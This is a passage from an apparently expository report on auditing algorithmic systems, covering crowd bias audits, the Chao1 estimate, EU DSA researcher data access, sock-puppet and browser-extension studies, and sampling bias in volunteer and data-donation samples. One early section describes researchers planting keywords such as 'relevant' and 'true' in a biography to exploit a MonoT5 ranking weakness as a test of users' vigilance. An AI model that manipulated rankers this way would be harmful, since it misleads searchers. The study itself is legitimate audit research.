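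Rezk and colleagues argue that a conventional audit would have left many of these concerns invisible. They did not run one for comparison, so the study can't show how much the participants added. A relevance score would miss the lack of women, but a researcher could find it by measuring gender balance. The facilitators had also helped the participants before they used the engine, by showing them a Wikipedia search for "chemist" that had the same lack of diversity and encouraging them to think about representation.

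For the last task, the researchers took a biography of Helen Keaney that normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol". They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and preview text. This exploited a known weakness in MonoT5 and lifted the biography into the top five. They showed only those five results to make the biography easier to spot.

Participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine. They became suspicious only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look at individual results. Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted MonoT5 too much because it had performed well earlier. That seems plausible, but every group did the tasks in the same order, so none saw the planted result before seeing MonoT5 do well. Tiredness near the end of a two-and-a-half-hour session could also have contributed. Experts might also have missed the planted result.

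The researchers also chose all the queries. A pharmacist or a parent of small children might look much more closely at results for a painkiller they use every week. The workshop participants had no such reason to care, which removed some of the advantage users are supposed to have.

### An atlas of everyday decisions

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, wanted to look beyond the settings that auditors usually choose, such as hiring and criminal justice. Their sampling frame was the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what Americans do all day into 465 activities. These include some that neither a researcher nor a user with a complaint would be likely to test, such as visiting a fishing tournament.

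The researchers paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 combinations. For each combination, a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote a situation with two reasonable choices. The researchers then had the model play 20 characters from each group and compared their choices. In one situation, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with all of the other characters. In another, all the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

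The researchers kept 506 cases in which groups differed by a statistically significant amount. If a situation showed no difference, the model could rewrite it up to three times. Alexander and colleagues therefore say that the atlas can't show how common such bias is. Repeated attempts also produce more chance differences. However, two other companies' models put the groups in the same order in over 92% of the 306 cases the researchers rechecked, so most of the differences are probably real features of how these models portray people.

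Next, 500 American adults recruited through the site Prolific looked at pairs drawn from those 306 cases and chose which of the two more deserved a review for bias, making 8,010 choices in total. The crowd therefore ranked test cases that the researchers had already found, although the title calls the atlas "crowd-audited". The study can't show whether lay people would have come up with different cases.

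Participants barely agreed with each other. On pairs that the researchers showed repeatedly, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their combined choices still showed a pattern, with 36 cases clearly above average in priority and 34 clearly below. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, only about 17 cases in total differed clearly from the average.

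Participants contributed a different sense of what matters. Auditors often rank problems by the size of the gap between groups, but for race and gender, the size made almost no difference to participants. They cared more about high stakes and about cases in which every character in a group did the same thing, which many saw as a sign of stereotyping. They also found meaning in trivial situations. At the fishing tournament, Hispanic characters joined in more than Native American ones, and one participant objected that this made Native Americans look less sociable.

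Yet participants accepted some stereotypes because they found them believable. The name-tag case came 276th out of 306, and one person wrote that the behaviour of the non-binary characters "actually seems believable". In another case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that this made women look scared, and another thought it was just what a woman would do. A few participants rejected results because they went against a stereotype. In one such result, men called their children's caregivers more often than women did.

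These remarks come from a small part of the study. The researchers analysed 451 written explanations from 88 people, only eight of whom openly used a stereotype to defend a result. But the same problem appeared among the Google Images participants who took search results as a picture of reality, and in a different way with the planted Tylenol result. Users are good at spotting what surprises them but much worse at spotting faults that fit their expectations, and asking more people with the same expectations will not help much.

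### Estimating what nobody has found

A community group that has collected dozens of problems will want to know whether it has found nearly all of them. Ecologists, who have the same question about species, often use an estimate called Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984. It relies on the rarest finds. If many problems have turned up only once, there are probably more to find, but if nearly every problem has turned up several times, few are likely to remain.

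Let f1 be the number of problems that people found exactly once and f2 the number they found exactly twice. The number still unseen is then at least about

f1² / (2 · f2)

If volunteers found 20 problems once and 10 twice, this gives 20² / (2 × 10) = 20, so at least about 20 problems remain unseen. If they also found 15 problems three or more times, they have found 45 out of an estimated total of at least 65, or at most about 69%.

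The formula assumes that volunteers find problems independently and come across each one λ times on average. The chance that they find a given problem exactly once is then λe^(−λ), and the chance that they find it exactly twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. If you square the first number and divide by twice the second, you get e^(−λ), the chance that they never find it. This works if all problems are equally easy to find. In practice some are much harder to find than others, so the formula underestimates the number of missed problems on average, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound.

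It is a bound only under certain conditions:

- Each find is independent of the others.
- The system does not change during the search.
- Whoever sorts the reports can tell when two of them describe the same problem.

The estimate depends on how the reports are sorted. If one person files "crops out women in headscarves" and "crops out Muslim women" as two problems and another files them as one, they will get different values of f1 and f2 from the same reports. The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small, and the formula does not work when f2 is zero. Statisticians then use a corrected version, f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)), which gives about 17 in the example above.

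Even when all this holds, the estimate covers only problems that this group of volunteers could have found. If none of them reads Arabic, they will never discover that a cropper cuts out Arabic text, and f1 and f2 will not show that a problem was missed.

Copying between volunteers breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose 10 of the 20 problems found once are posted in a group chat, and one other member reproduces and reports each one. Now f1 is 10 and f2 is 20, so the estimate drops from 20 unseen problems to 100 / 40, or 2.5. The group appears to have found almost every problem, even though it has found no new ones.

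Copied reports distort the estimate when they repeat rare finds. Thousands of people repeating a famous find, such as the Obama and McConnell strip, doesn't affect it, because a problem with thousands of reports counts towards neither f1 nor f2. Copying can also raise the estimate. If members repeat five of the problems the group had found twice, f2 falls from 10 to 5 and the estimate doubles to 40.

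A bounty that pays only for new problems discourages duplicate reports, because people gain nothing by reporting a problem somebody else has already claimed. If this had left five of the 10 twice-reported problems with only one report, f1 would be 25 and f2 would be 5, and the estimate would rise to about 62. An organiser who wants to use Chao1 should therefore accept duplicates and, if possible, pay for them too.

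The simplest protection is to have volunteers work alone and submit their finds before seeing anyone else's reports. It also helps to count people instead of reports, so that someone who reports the same problem twice is counted once. DeVos and colleagues kept their diaries separate from the later group discussions, which is roughly the right order. But all their participants had first done the same interview tasks, and after searching for "thug" some went on to try "criminal" and "police". A shared example at the start of an audit can make people's finds overlap almost as much as copying does, so the instructions for volunteers should not include one.

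## Getting access to the system

A good list of test cases is useless if auditors can't run them. Twitter let outsiders test its cropping model directly, but few companies do anything similar. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools, and many struggled to get good data. Companies tend to give more access to auditors they employ or hire, but can then also decide what those auditors look at, as HireVue did.

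Outsiders have five main routes to evidence.

| Route | Who can use it | What it shows | What it hides | How the company can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interfaces, such as web pages, ad libraries and data feeds | Anyone, though feeds often require registration | What the company publishes | Most personalisation, and anything the company leaves out | Charge for it, limit it or shut it down |
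| Sock puppets | Anyone with the skill and money to run them | How the system responds to a chosen profile | Whether real users get the same treatment | Detect and ban the accounts |
| Browser extensions | Groups that can write one and find volunteers | What real people see in their browsers | What people see in phone apps, and what non-volunteers see | Change the page's code, suspend accounts or threaten to sue |
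| Requests for one's own data | Anyone with a legal right to their data | What the company has recorded about that person | Other people's records, and often how the system used the data | Delay, send incomplete files or refuse the request as excessive |
| Access granted by law | Researchers who meet the law's conditions | Potentially, the company's internal records | Data that researchers don't know to ask for | Ask the regulator to change the request, or read the law narrowly |

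Public interfaces are the easiest form of access for auditors to use, but also the easiest for companies to withdraw. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Even a legally required interface can have large gaps. TikTok runs a public ad library to comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The library also lists videos in which creators promote products without paying TikTok, but only if the creator has switched on a disclosure setting. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers and found that some mentioned a deal only in a hashtag or a discount code. Those videos don't appear in the library, so nobody can use it to measure undisclosed advertising.

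Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask any organisation, including lenders, employers and social networks, for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three months for complex requests. One person's file rarely shows a pattern, so people have to pool their files, as Uber drivers have done.

### Facebook and the browser extensions

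In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) released Ad Observer, a browser extension for studying political advertising. It sent them copies of the ads that Facebook showed each volunteer, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person saw them. Facebook's ad library didn't include this targeting information. The researchers published the ads on a website called the Ad Observatory.

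Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. They continued, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and the ad library's data feed. The company said the extension collected information about people who had never installed it, such as usernames and links to profiles. It also cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

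The researchers replied that the people in question were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and said the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends. The FTC's acting head of consumer protection also objected, writing to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undermined Facebook's legal argument but did not require the company to restore the accounts.

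Facebook had offered researchers targeting data on political ads in an environment it controlled. That dataset left out ads shown fewer than 100 times, and outsiders would have had to trust the company's selection if Ad Observer had not given them a way to check it.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, had a similar dispute over Instagram, which Facebook also owned. From March 2020 about 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds, so that AlgorithmWatch could study which posts the algorithm favoured. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's ban on automated data collection. Facebook said the project also broke the GDPR, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter.

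AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, decided it could not risk a court case against a company of that size, and ended the study in July 2021. It said its server deleted other people's data on arrival and that anyone could check this in its published code. Facebook denied that it had intended to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue in a form that complied with its terms.

Facebook's privacy objection was probably stronger against AlgorithmWatch. A feed contains private individuals' posts, and AlgorithmWatch said that some of these individuals' data left the volunteers' computers before it was deleted. An extension that removes such data in the browser would be easier to defend. But no court ruled on either dispute, and Facebook prevailed through account suspensions and the prospect of legal costs. A community group with less money than AlgorithmWatch would be even easier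 to stop.

### Testing TikTok without its help

Sock puppets are fake users, so they avoid the problem of volunteers' privacy. Solarova and colleagues used them to check whether TikTok obeys a DSA rule against showing minors ads based on profiling, which here means using data about people to infer their interests.

In December 2025 the researchers ran pairs of automated accounts through internet connections in Germany. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, but both had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. Each account spent a day searching for its topic, then an hour a day for ten days scrolling through TikTok's main feed. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each video matched the account's interest. The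 account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

The accounts saw 7,095 videos. A second AI model used three frames from each to sort the ads into those that companies pay TikTok to show ("formal ads") and promotional videos that creators or brands post themselves. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and their labels matched the model's for about nine in ten. The table gives the number of ads that matched each account's interest.

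| Account | Formal ads | Creators' and brands' own promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, minor | None shown | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

Formal ads made up about 1% of the videos TikTok showed these minors and 11% of those it showed the adults. The accounts in each pair differed mainly in their date of birth, so age is the most likely reason for the difference.

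Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiling, but the evidence is weak. The three minors saw only 28 formal ads in total. Three of the seven shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. This difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test, though they say the numbers are too small to rely on. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a probability of about 8% that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. The audit therefore neither shows that TikTok profiled minors for formal ads nor rules it out.

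There is much less doubt about the other promotions. Of the 237 shown to minors' accounts, 217 matched the account's interest. The researchers compared each account with others of the same age to allow for topics that are common on TikTok. Beauty made up 92% of these promotions for the minor's account interested in beauty, but 6% for the other two minors' accounts. Errors by the AI model could not plausibly explain such a gap.

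Only 14 of the 237 carried the label that creators are supposed to use. The DSA's ban doesn't cover either kind, because the law counts something as an ad only if the platform is paid to promote it. TikTok can therefore obey the rule while still showing minors promotions that match their interests.

The paper's headline comparison exaggerates the difference between age groups because it compares different kinds of ad as well as different ages. The paper reports that this profiling of minors was five to eight times stronger than the profiling in adults' formal ads. For the same kind of promotion, adults' feeds also closely matched their interests, though somewhat less so. The matching may also have little to do with advertising. An account that likes every beauty video will get more beauty videos, and some of them will be promotions. This would still matter to a parent, but it suggests that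 the ordinary recommendation system is responsible, rather than a separate method of targeting children.

Three pairs of new accounts in one country, each with a single interest, are too narrow a sample to support the researchers' view that their findings generalise to other topics and places. Real teenagers have several interests and years of history on the app. A community group could help by asking teenagers and parents to describe realistic profiles for the accounts.

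Automated accounts may also break TikTok's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits their use in research on risks to society. Their argument has some support from the European Commission's decision to fine X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. But creating fake users is different from collecting public posts, and a platform could still argue that a personalised feed isn't public.

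### Access under Article 40

Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. It does not cover most hiring software or credit scoring. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. They have until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

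Researchers can ask for two kinds of data. The first is data that is already publicly accessible on a company's service, which they request directly from the company under Article 40(12). They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what they need to study "systemic risks". These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) confirm that people at non-profit bodies, organisations and associations can qualify, so a civil-society group does not need a university to apply.

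For non-public data, Article 40(4) of the DSA requires "vetted researcher" status. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Besides meeting the conditions for public data, applicants must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can also study how well a company's measures against systemic risks work. The DSA's preamble allows "research organisation" to include civil-society bodies that conduct scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A tenants' union that occasionally collects screenshots would struggle to meet that description.

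The procedure comes from a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopted to supplement the law. It took effect on 29 October 2025 and works as follows:

1. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform is based.
2. The regulator where the platform is based makes the decision, normally within 80 working days of the application.
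3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get access, for example by download or in a secure computing environment.
4. The company can ask for changes, for instance because it does not have the data. Commercial interests are not automatically a reason to refuse, though they can justify stricter security.

Companies should publish catalogues of the data they hold. Researchers can request data that isn't listed, but they can't easily request a record they have never heard of. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who found the catalogues superficial so far.

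### Requests and enforcement in late 2026

Article 40(4) had produced very little data by autumn 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications up to 19 May, all still under assessment. Regulators had not approved any by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on the same talk. Some regulators were still at an early stage. Slovenia's, for example, scheduled a meeting for 2 December to start a network of interested researchers, and Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, says the regulator plans to write guidelines in 2027.

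*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator replied that the application had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved its status or shown enough independence from commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so a group without experience will probably need help.

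Public data is easier to get, but access depends heavily on the company. According to Bruns's website, Snurblog, reports that researchers submitted to a tracker at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin suggest that X rejects about three quarters of requests, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Companies also disagree about what counts as public.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far it has fined X, partly over researchers' access, and accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. Meta's case seems only partly settled. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, from 30 November 2026, covers tools for reporting content and appealing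 against decisions, with no mention of researchers.

### Options for groups without researcher status

A community group that can't meet these conditions still has several options. Its members can request their own data under the GDPR and pool the results. Anyone can use the ad libraries and the DSA Transparency Database, which records platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content. The group can also form a non-profit association and apply for public data, if it can store the data securely.

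For non-public data, a community group's most realistic option is to work with a university that applies in its own name. The group can help write the research question, but it may never see individual records, because the regulator approves named researchers and sets the security conditions. Before applying, the partners should agree on which results the group will receive and who decides what to publish.

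Groups can also report obstruction. The European Commission won't rule on individual refusals to provide public data, but it uses complaints to look for patterns. It is reviewing the DSA as a whole, and *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites comments from civil society and the public until 22 January 2027.

### How restricted data change the result

Access to some data is not always enough for an audit. Under Article 40, researchers should take only the data they need, and companies may prefer to share totals or artificial records. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) at the Oxford Internet Institute simulated audits to find out how such restrictions affect the results. They tested whether an algorithm disadvantages a group, for example by recommending parole less often for non-White defendants, and compared the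 findings under different kinds of access.

Totals for each group worked well for measuring disparities, even with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's record. But totals don't let auditors investigate why a gap exists or examine a group that the company didn't count separately. The noise also distorts rates more in small groups. An error of five people changes the rate by 0.05 percentage points in a group of 10,000 and by 12.5 points in a group of 40.

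Auditing with individual records that had information missing was riskier, and the errors tended to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more past arrests, which is 30% of one group and 15% of another. If the company withholds the arrest column and the auditors fill in an average of one arrest for everyone, the model flags nobody and the gap disappears.

Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) also tended to hide disparities. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using it for audits and recommend secure environments where auditors can analyse the real records. Under the delegated act, which allows for such environments, companies should not restrict which analytical tools researchers use there unless the regulator has set that condition.

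These were simulations, so the size of the error in a real audit could be quite different, but the direction is useful to know. If auditors find a large disparity in incomplete records, the company can't easily dismiss it by pointing to the gaps. If they find none, they should ask which columns the system uses that they did not receive. An applicant under Article 40(4) can prepare by explaining why each of those columns is necessary, since requesting too few could produce a falsely reassuring result.

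## Recruiting participants and correcting the sample

Leaving people out of a sample can distort an audit as badly as leaving columns out of the data. Auditors therefore have to decide whom the result should describe before they recruit anyone. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes using posts from a Reddit forum to study people who use ChatGPT, and concedes that these users are "a very particular choice" of public. The users of a tool that screens job applicants are recruiters, so a sample of users would leave out everyone the tool rejects.

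### Four ways to recruit

Auditors can recruit participants through an open call, an organisation that affected people already belong to, a website where people take part in online studies for pay, or a panel.

| Route | Who is likely to be over-represented | Cost | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | People with a grievance, an interest in technology or a link to the organiser | Little per person, but somebody has to build the tool and publicise it | Hard to know, since nobody counts the people who ignored the call |
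| An organisation's members | People the organisation reaches easily and who share its concerns | Mostly organisers' time | Organisers can follow up, but published figures are scarce |
| Paid online participants | People with spare time who are used to online studies | A fee for each task | Probably low for a short task, higher if they have to install software or fetch records |
| Panel | People who trust the researchers and own the right device | High: survey company's fees, payments to participants, replacements | Often very high, but researchers can measure it |

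An open call influences who takes part in an audit. For example, AlgorithmWatch's 1,500 Instagram volunteers had to hear about the project and trust AlgorithmWatch enough to install its software. They may well have followed different accounts from the average Instagram user.

An organisation can recruit people who would ignore a request from a stranger. The Colorado drivers let a service access their Uber accounts, which is a lot for an unfamiliar researcher to ask. But people often join an organisation for a reason related to the subject of the audit, such as low pay.

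Researchers can recruit paid participants quickly, as Alexander and colleagues did with 500 Americans on Prolific. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Researchers at a workshop Dai ran in August 2026 discussed how this pay affects who takes part, but they did not know.

With a panel, researchers know whom they invited, so they can compare the people who joined with the people who refused. But the term "panel" can be misleading, because many commercial panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, from whom the company fills quotas for age, sex and education. Such a panel can match the country on those three characteristics and still differ from it in other ways.

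### Why 20,000 volunteers can be worth 200

It is tempting to think that a large enough crowd of volunteers will average out its own oddities. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that the gap between a sample's average and the population's average is always

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the reference population and n is the number who take part. σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies from person to person. ρ is the correlation between taking part and the outcome, and it is zero when participants and non-participants have the same average outcome.

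Take a platform with 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom saw a scam advertisement last month. For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If 20,000 people volunteer and ρ is 0.01, then

error = 0.01 × √(980,000 / 20,000) × 0.3 = 0.01 × 7 × 0.3 = 0.021

If 2.42% of the people who saw a scam volunteer, compared with 1.95% of everyone else, the correlation between seeing a scam and volunteering is only 0.01. Nobody running the audit would notice this difference, but the audit would report 12.1% when the true figure is 10%, an error of 2.1 percentage points.

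The typical error of a random sample is about σ / √n. This equals 0.021 when n is about 204, so the 20,000 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 200 people drawn at random. The volunteer sample is also more likely to mislead, because the usual margin of error leaves out ρ and comes to only 0.4 points either way for 20,000 people. The auditors would confidently report a figure between 11.7% and 12.5%, while auditors with 200 random people would report a margin of about 4 points and know to be careful.

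Recruiting more volunteers may not reduce the bias. Suppose the audit attracts 100,000 people, and those who saw a scam are still about 24% more likely to join than those who didn't. The estimate is still 12.1%, but its margin of error shrinks to 0.2 points. Meng warns that larger datasets can make us more confident in a wrong result.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He compared a large survey with the votes and estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from 400 people drawn at random.

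Self-selection is less of a problem in small communities. Even in a random sample, the correlation ρ between being in the sample and the outcome measured isn't exactly zero. Chance gives it a typical size of about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For a million people that is 0.001, so a ρ of 0.01 is ten times what chance would typically produce. For 10,000 people it is 0.01. If a tenants' association audits a landlord with 10,000 tenants and 200 of them join, a ρ of 0.01 produces an error no larger than the typical error of a random sample of 200. If a system treats everybody identically, the standard deviation σ of the outcome is zero, and one volunteer is enough to measure how it treats them all.

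Auditors can't calculate ρ from their own data, because everyone in the data took part. Meng could do so only because the true result was known after the election. Auditors can still try several plausible values and report how much each would change their estimate. They can also ask everyone they invite a question related to the outcome, such as whether they have ever seen a scam advertisement, and compare the answers of people who join with those of people who don't.

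### Weighting the sample

Weighting means counting some participants more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. If half of a platform's users are under 40, but 800 of an audit's 1,000 volunteers are, weighting counts each volunteer under 40 less and each older volunteer more.

| Age | Share of users | Volunteers | Weight | Volunteers who saw a scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
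| Under 40 | 50% | 800 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 80 (10%) |
| 40 and over | 50% | 200 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 60 (30%) |

Of the 1,000 volunteers, 140 saw a scam, so the unweighted rate is 14%. The weighted rate is (80 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5) / 1,000, or 20%, which is the better estimate if the older volunteers resemble other older users.

But suppose the call for volunteers mentioned scams, and older people who had seen one were keener to join. If the true rate among older users is 15%, and the younger volunteers are typical, the true rate for the whole platform is 12.5%. The unweighted figure is then 1.5 percentage points too high, and the weighted figure is 7.5 points too high. Weighting corrected the share of older people in the sample, but it also gave more influence to older volunteers, who were more likely than other older users to have seen a scam.

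Weighting also makes the result depend more heavily on a few people, which makes it less precise. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. That gives 640 here, so the 1,000 weighted volunteers are about as informative as 640 people who all count equally.

Auditors usually weight by age, sex and education because official statistics exist for them, but the number of hours people spend on a platform may have more influence on what they see. Often only the company knows how those hours vary across its users. Meng concludes that weighting often reduces the error, but has only a remote chance of making ρ as small as random sampling would in a large population. Achieving that would require auditors to know almost exactly how likely each person was to take part.

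### Who completes a data donation

To donate data, a person typically has to request a file from the platform, wait for it, download it and upload it to the researchers. Many people who agree to this never finish. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked over 900 German Facebook users for two packages of data. About 80% were willing, but around a third of those succeeded. People who trusted the researchers were more likely both to agree and to finish. This is encouraging for audits that recruit through a trusted organisation, although the study did not test that kind of recruitment.

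Asking people whether they would donate data is a poor guide to who will. In *Validating a willingness to share measure*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) gave survey respondents hypothetical requests, then made the same people a real request nine months later. The responses to the two were only moderately related. Stated willingness depended more on attitudes, while actual donation depended more on demographic characteristics.

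*Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) is the best recent comparison across platforms. The researchers surveyed 2,318 people who used at least one of the four platforms. They recruited them from a German online panel with quotas for age, sex and education, and oversampled young adults. They offered €5 for the first donation and €3 for each further one. They first asked for donations in August and September 2024, then invited everyone again in February and March 2025. The percentages below are shares of the participants who used each platform.

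| Platform | Donated in 2024 | Donated in 2025 | 2024 donors who did not donate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7.7% | 10.6% | 71% |
| Instagram | 8.2% | 9.9% | 74% |
| TikTok | 5.8% | 7.2% | 84% |
| Facebook | 6.8% | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The Facebook figures for 2025 are unusable because the company changed the structure of its files during the study, and the researchers' software lost an unknown number of donations.

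The researchers think that taking part once may make people more likely to donate. But only half of the original participants answered the second survey, and those who did were probably more cooperative. The number of donors fell from 297 to 162. Auditors who want to follow the same people for six months should plan to lose most of them. Comparisons between platforms also need extra care. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, warn that uneven participation can affect such comparisons, since a difference between TikTok and YouTube users may partly be a difference in who donates.

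Donors could also delete records before submitting them. Only 13% did so in 2024, but they tended to remove a lot, with those who deleted Facebook records removing about 80% of each affected type on average. Donors mostly deleted easily readable records, such as searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted TikTok viewing history, which appeared as a list of times and links. An audit of recommended videos would therefore lose little data, but an audit of search results could lose a lot. Those who deleted records were also younger, with an average age of 31 compared with 38 for other donors.

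*How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) reports that more people dropped out when researchers asked for a longer Facebook or Instagram history, largely because the platform took longer to deliver the file. Slow delivery can therefore shrink an audit's sample even when the platform grants every request.

This bias may not always distort findings. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose team invited about 4,600 members of a random sample of the Dutch population to donate data, and about 500 did. The donors were older, better educated, more skilled with technology, more trusting of science and less left-leaning than the rest. Yet the relationships between people's characteristics and their use of news, search engines and social media were often similar among donors and in the full sample, though a few changed direction. De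 León's team therefore considers donation more defensible than its critics do.

This helps an audit that compares groups more than one that estimates prevalence. If donors are better educated than other people, the estimated share of people who see a scam could be badly wrong even when the estimated gap between men and women is about right. There is also no standard correction, because the bias differs between studies. These Dutch donors were older than average, while several other studies found younger donors.

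### The Citizen Browser panel

The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) gives an unusually frank account of how a panel fell short of its targets. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, started the Citizen Browser project to record what Facebook showed to different kinds of people. When The Markup announced the project, SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that it would have 1,200 participants, forming "statistically valid samples of the American population".

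A survey company invited a nationally representative group of adults and paid those who joined. Each person installed an application and signed in to Facebook through it. The application loaded their home page and the groups and pages that Facebook suggested one to three times a day. Software removed names and other identifying details before anyone at The Markup saw the data.

Participants needed a desktop or laptop computer, the Chrome browser and an active Facebook account. About 95% of the people the project approached did not complete registration. The Markup mainly blames distrust of the software and worries about privacy. The table compares the panel in December 2020 with the country as a whole.

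| Group | Panel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 51% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6% | 16% |
| Black | 9% | 12% |
| No education beyond high school | 16% | 38% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 21% of adults |
| Voted for Trump, among 2020 voters | 31% | 47% |
| Voted for Biden, among 2020 voters | 66% | 51% |

Two of the comparisons differ from those The Markup published. Its national age figures add up to only 78%, apparently because the total includes children, and this hides the panel's shortage of people over 65. Its voting figures include non-voters for the panel but not for the country. The largest gap may be in non-voters, who made up 7% of the panel but about a third of eligible Americans in 2020.

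The computer requirement explains part of the imbalance. About a quarter of Black and Hispanic households relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12% of White households. Weighting could make each Hispanic panellist count nearly three times, but those panellists all had computers, so they might not represent people who use Facebook only on a phone well.

The project was also expensive. The Markup says it took ten months and eight engineers, with help from about a dozen other people. By January 2021 it was analysing the feeds of more than 2,200 paid panellists. Only about 1,000 took part at any one time, and The Markup recruited replacements as people left.

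One of the first articles compared the news stories that Trump and Biden voters saw about the attack on the US Capitol, and found that very few reached both groups. Having too few Trump voters makes such a comparison less precise, but does not bias it. The greater worry is that Trump voters who let a news organisation record their Facebook feeds are probably not typical. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference Facebook caused, because the two groups had different friends and followed different pages.

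### Two answers about YouTube

In the late 2010s, critics said YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Researchers tested this with panels and sock puppets, and seemed to reach different conclusions. YouTube may have changed its system in the years since, so these studies are now more useful as a lesson in sampling than as evidence about the site.

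Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record what a panel of real people watched and what YouTube recommended to them (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*). Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained automated accounts to look like people with a particular political leaning (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*).

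| | Chen and colleagues | Haroon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,181 American adults, July to December 2020 | About 100,000 automated accounts |
| Videos watched | Whatever people chose | 100 random political videos of one leaning, for 30 seconds each, then recommended videos |
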